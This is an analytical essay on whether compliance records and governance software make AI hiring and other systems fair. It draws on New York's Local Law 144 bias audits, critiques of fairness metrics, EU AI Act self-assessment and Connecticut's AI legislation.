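A firm can keep complete compliance records for an AI system that still treats people unfairly. Several critics think laws built around such records make this more likely, because firms, regulators and courts may stop looking beyond them. These critics wrote about compliance tools, audits and self-assessment in general, not about Fuelle or Credo AI, so their objections apply to Fuelle's argument only where it relies on the same methods.

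### Paperwork as proof

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms that a law requires without achieving its purpose. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described the pattern in American employment law. Statutes banned discrimination without specifying exactly what employers had to do, so employers created equal-opportunity policies and complaint procedures. Judges gradually accepted these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later argued that something similar was happening in privacy law, where the vendors of compliance software help decide what compliance means.

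The same could happen with AI. A company could install a policy pack and have staff complete the checklist, and years later its lawyers could present the report as proof that it took care. Legislators can encourage this by giving paperwork legal weight. In a statement published by the ACLU of Connecticut, public-interest groups objected to the "rebuttable presumptions and affirmative defenses" in an AI bill the state was considering. A rebuttable presumption requires a court to assume something, such as that a company took reasonable care, until the other side disproves it. The groups also wanted companies to be required to mitigate any discrimination their impact assessments uncovered. Without that requirement, a company could find and accurately record a harm without doing anything about it.

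Connecticut's later law rules out the crudest version of this defence. According to DCI Consulting's *Connecticut’s New AI Law*, an employer cannot defend against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated hiring tool.

Fuelle's best answer is that good governance involves more than documents. Three of the seven principles in Fuelle's January 2025 article (system tests, human oversight and independent evaluation) require work beyond keeping records. If a rejected applicant sues, records also give the applicant and the court something to examine.

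### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some idea of what happens when a law relies on published documents. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. The supermarket chain's tool would have a ratio of 0.6 for women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.6 figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

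For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for employers' audits and notices as job applicants might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13, with only 11 employers posting both.

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those people reach. The employer decides whether its tool fits that description. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that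 answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, a common warning level in American employment law. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This fits the suspicion that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, though the researchers could not prove it.

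In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger collection, all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and found that just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is less favourable than the previous one, but the two are easier to reconcile than they seem because a single audit contains many ratios.

The city did little to find out what employers were leaving out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's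 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Because all 32 companies had published something, this review could not reveal employers that had ignored the law altogether.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to research why so few people complain. Enforcement therefore still depends mainly on applicants, who often cannot know whether the law covers the tool that rejected them.

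Local Law 144 was a test of mandatory publication with weak enforcement, not of governance platforms. Better internal records would have helped in one respect, because an employer with a good inventory would have a dated explanation of why it considered its tool exempt, and an investigator could ask to see it.

Wright and colleagues also think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers pause, measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That supports Fuelle's view that the governance process can change what a firm does, although one employer's account is weak evidence.

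### Faulty measures

A careful record of a bad test is still misleading. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a report by the World Privacy Forum, examined 18 AI governance tools in detail. They use the term broadly, for anything from a questionnaire to testing software. Seven of the 18, or 39%, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised:

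| Method | Purpose | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's | It is a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, and software applies it without that context |
| SHAP | Estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output | It can mislead on complex models, and many data scientists misread its scores |
| LIME | Explains one output by building a simpler model around it | It samples at random, so repeating it can give a different explanation |

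The 80% threshold needs care because it doesn't account for sample size. A tool that selects four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A tool that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although it selected 900 fewer women than men.

The sample in *Risky Analysis* consisted mainly of tools from governments and international bodies, such as Singapore's AI Verify and the OECD's catalogue of tools. It included no commercial governance platforms, so the 39% is not an error rate for Credo AI or its competitors. A mention was also enough to count, so the US Government Accountability Office made the list because its guidance gave as an example AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit with one component based on the 80% threshold. *Risky Analysis* found that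 official guidance often points people towards disputed methods, but it did not establish how many of them got a wrong answer.

Missing data can distort even a sensible measure. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, women's true selection rate would be 45 out of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64.

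Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for New York's published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where they knew how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case, where all those applicants belonged to one group. When the researchers spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

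Compliance software can pass such weaknesses on to its customers, because a program that calculates exactly what a law requires will miss whatever the law misses. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building a product for Local Law 144 at the auditing firm Eticas. They found problems with the law's metrics, its data requirements and the groups it covers.

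Fuelle wrote that responsible AI was "transitioning from an art to a science" as experts developed standards and benchmarks with scientific rigour. Better standards would help, but a firm has to choose its tests before those standards are ready. Fuelle also expected "judgment calls" about acceptable risk, which a regulator can't make well if the measurements it relies on are wrong.

Kaye and Dixon do not want firms to give up on governance tools, but they ask developers to publish the results of any validation, explain where a tool should and should not be used, and disclose who paid for it. A platform vendor could do this for every test it offers. Under Fuelle's seven principles, firms should test their AI systems, but the principles don't mention validating the tests.

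### Firms that assess themselves

In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung criticise the Act's reliance on self-assessment, arguing that the law leaves "critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers themselves", without adequate oversight or effective redress. Both know the Act's origins well, since Yeung was a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI and Smuha coordinated the group.

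They trace the problem to the decision to regulate AI like products such as toys, radio equipment and fertilisers. A radio works much the same anywhere, but the effect of a hiring tool depends on who applies, what the employer wants and whether recruiters read past the top of the list. The provider sees little of this when it assesses the tool before sale.

Smuha and Yeung also object that providers can decide for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list really is high-risk. New York employers can similarly decide whether Local Law 144 applies to them. The Act requires providers to document their decision, which makes it easier to check afterwards, but only if an authority asks for the file.

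Governance software organises evidence but doesn't change who selects it. A vendor that ran five fairness tests could upload only the three that its tool passed. AI inventories have the same weakness. A separate state audit in 2026 criticised New York City for relying on its own agencies to report the AI they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools, but that does not show how many were missing.

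Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wants independent third parties to test high-risk AI against benchmarks for accuracy, fairness, privacy and other qualities. In comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, it also called for public results, strong enforcement and legal powers for public-interest researchers to investigate. It warned regulators not to rely on such accountability measures alone, and said they should ban technologies that are too risky to deploy.

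Fuelle accepts part of this case, since independent evaluation is one of the seven principles. New York's experience suggests that hiring an outside auditor is not enough. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings.

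Some auditors used artificial data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Even an auditor fully independent of the employer would learn nothing from such a test about how the tool treats real people. The law also lets employers pool data, so an employer may publish an audit with little or no data on its own applicants.

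### Someone else's model

The problem of access is worse when a firm builds on a general-purpose model. A bank that uses one for a customer chatbot can record the chatbot's purpose, test its answers about mortgages and name the responsible manager, but those records would not show whether the underlying model could help a criminal break into a computer network. Finding out takes specialised testing, which the model's developer or an expert evaluator is much better placed to do. Kaye and Dixon warn more generally that some governance tools may not work on third-party systems, whose inner workings buyers often cannot see.

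Documentation from the developer fills part of the gap. A bill before the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) proposed that developers of general-purpose models give deployers the documents needed to complete an impact assessment, understand the model's outputs and monitor its performance. The documents would help the bank judge whether its chatbot treats customers fairly. The bank would learn about dangerous capabilities from them only if the developer had tested for those capabilities and included the results.

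Fuelle's approach can still be useful once somebody else has found the danger. If a developer announced that one of its models could be tricked into revealing private data, a bank with a good inventory could quickly find every system that used the model and switch off the riskiest. Without an inventory, the search might take weeks. But an inventory cannot uncover such a flaw, and record-keeping by customers cannot replace safety work by the developer.

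### The conditions Fuelle and Aldana set

Fuelle and Aldana anticipated some of these criticisms in September 2023. They told the Connecticut task force that firms should either publish their impact assessments or have a third party or the government audit them. They also said that an assessment should cover actual as well as potential harm. The supermarket chain would therefore have to consider, before buying its hiring tool, whether the tool might disadvantage women, and check later whether it had.

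| Objection | What the conditions add | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork counts as proof | Outsiders can compare the file with what happened to people | A court or regulator may still accept the file too easily |
| The measures may be wrong | Experts can spot a bad test, and actual harm may contradict a good score | The firm may lack the data for a better test |
| The firm supplies its own evidence | Someone else examines closed assessments | The auditor needs access, and the firm may choose and pay the auditor |
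| The buyer knows little about the model | Almost nothing | The developer or a specialist must test the model |

The condition about actual harm may be the most valuable. New York's audits report selection rates, but an employer can comply without finding out whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well. Looking for actual harm would mean following up complaints, reading a sample of rejected applications and comparing the tool's choices with those of good recruiters. This takes much more work than calculating a ratio, and software can do only some of it.

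Publication is a less reliable safeguard. Even after training, students in Wright and colleagues' study had trouble finding New York's audits, and none of the reports they found had enough information to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports, a partner in that study, concluded in *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits. Researchers and journalists can make better use of public assessments, provided that firms also publish unfavorable ones.

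A firm can use governance software without meeting any of these conditions. It can write its own assessment, list only the harms it expects, and keep the report private and unaudited. Its dashboard would look the same as if it had met the conditions. The AI Act would not stop the vendor of a hiring tool from working this way. For such a firm, the first three objections still mostly apply, and the software may even make a weak assessment look more convincing.

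Fuelle's January 2025 article is less demanding than the Connecticut presentation. It lists impact assessments, independent evaluation and transparency as separate principles, and does not repeat that a closed assessment needs an outside audit. Fuelle fairly warns that governance has no "silver bullet", but unlike the 2023 conditions, this warning doesn't show a customer which missing piece would make the records untrustworthy.

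Connecticut has since passed an AI law that includes a pilot scheme, beginning in July 2027, for independent verification organisations. BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, notes that the state has not yet approved any verifiers.
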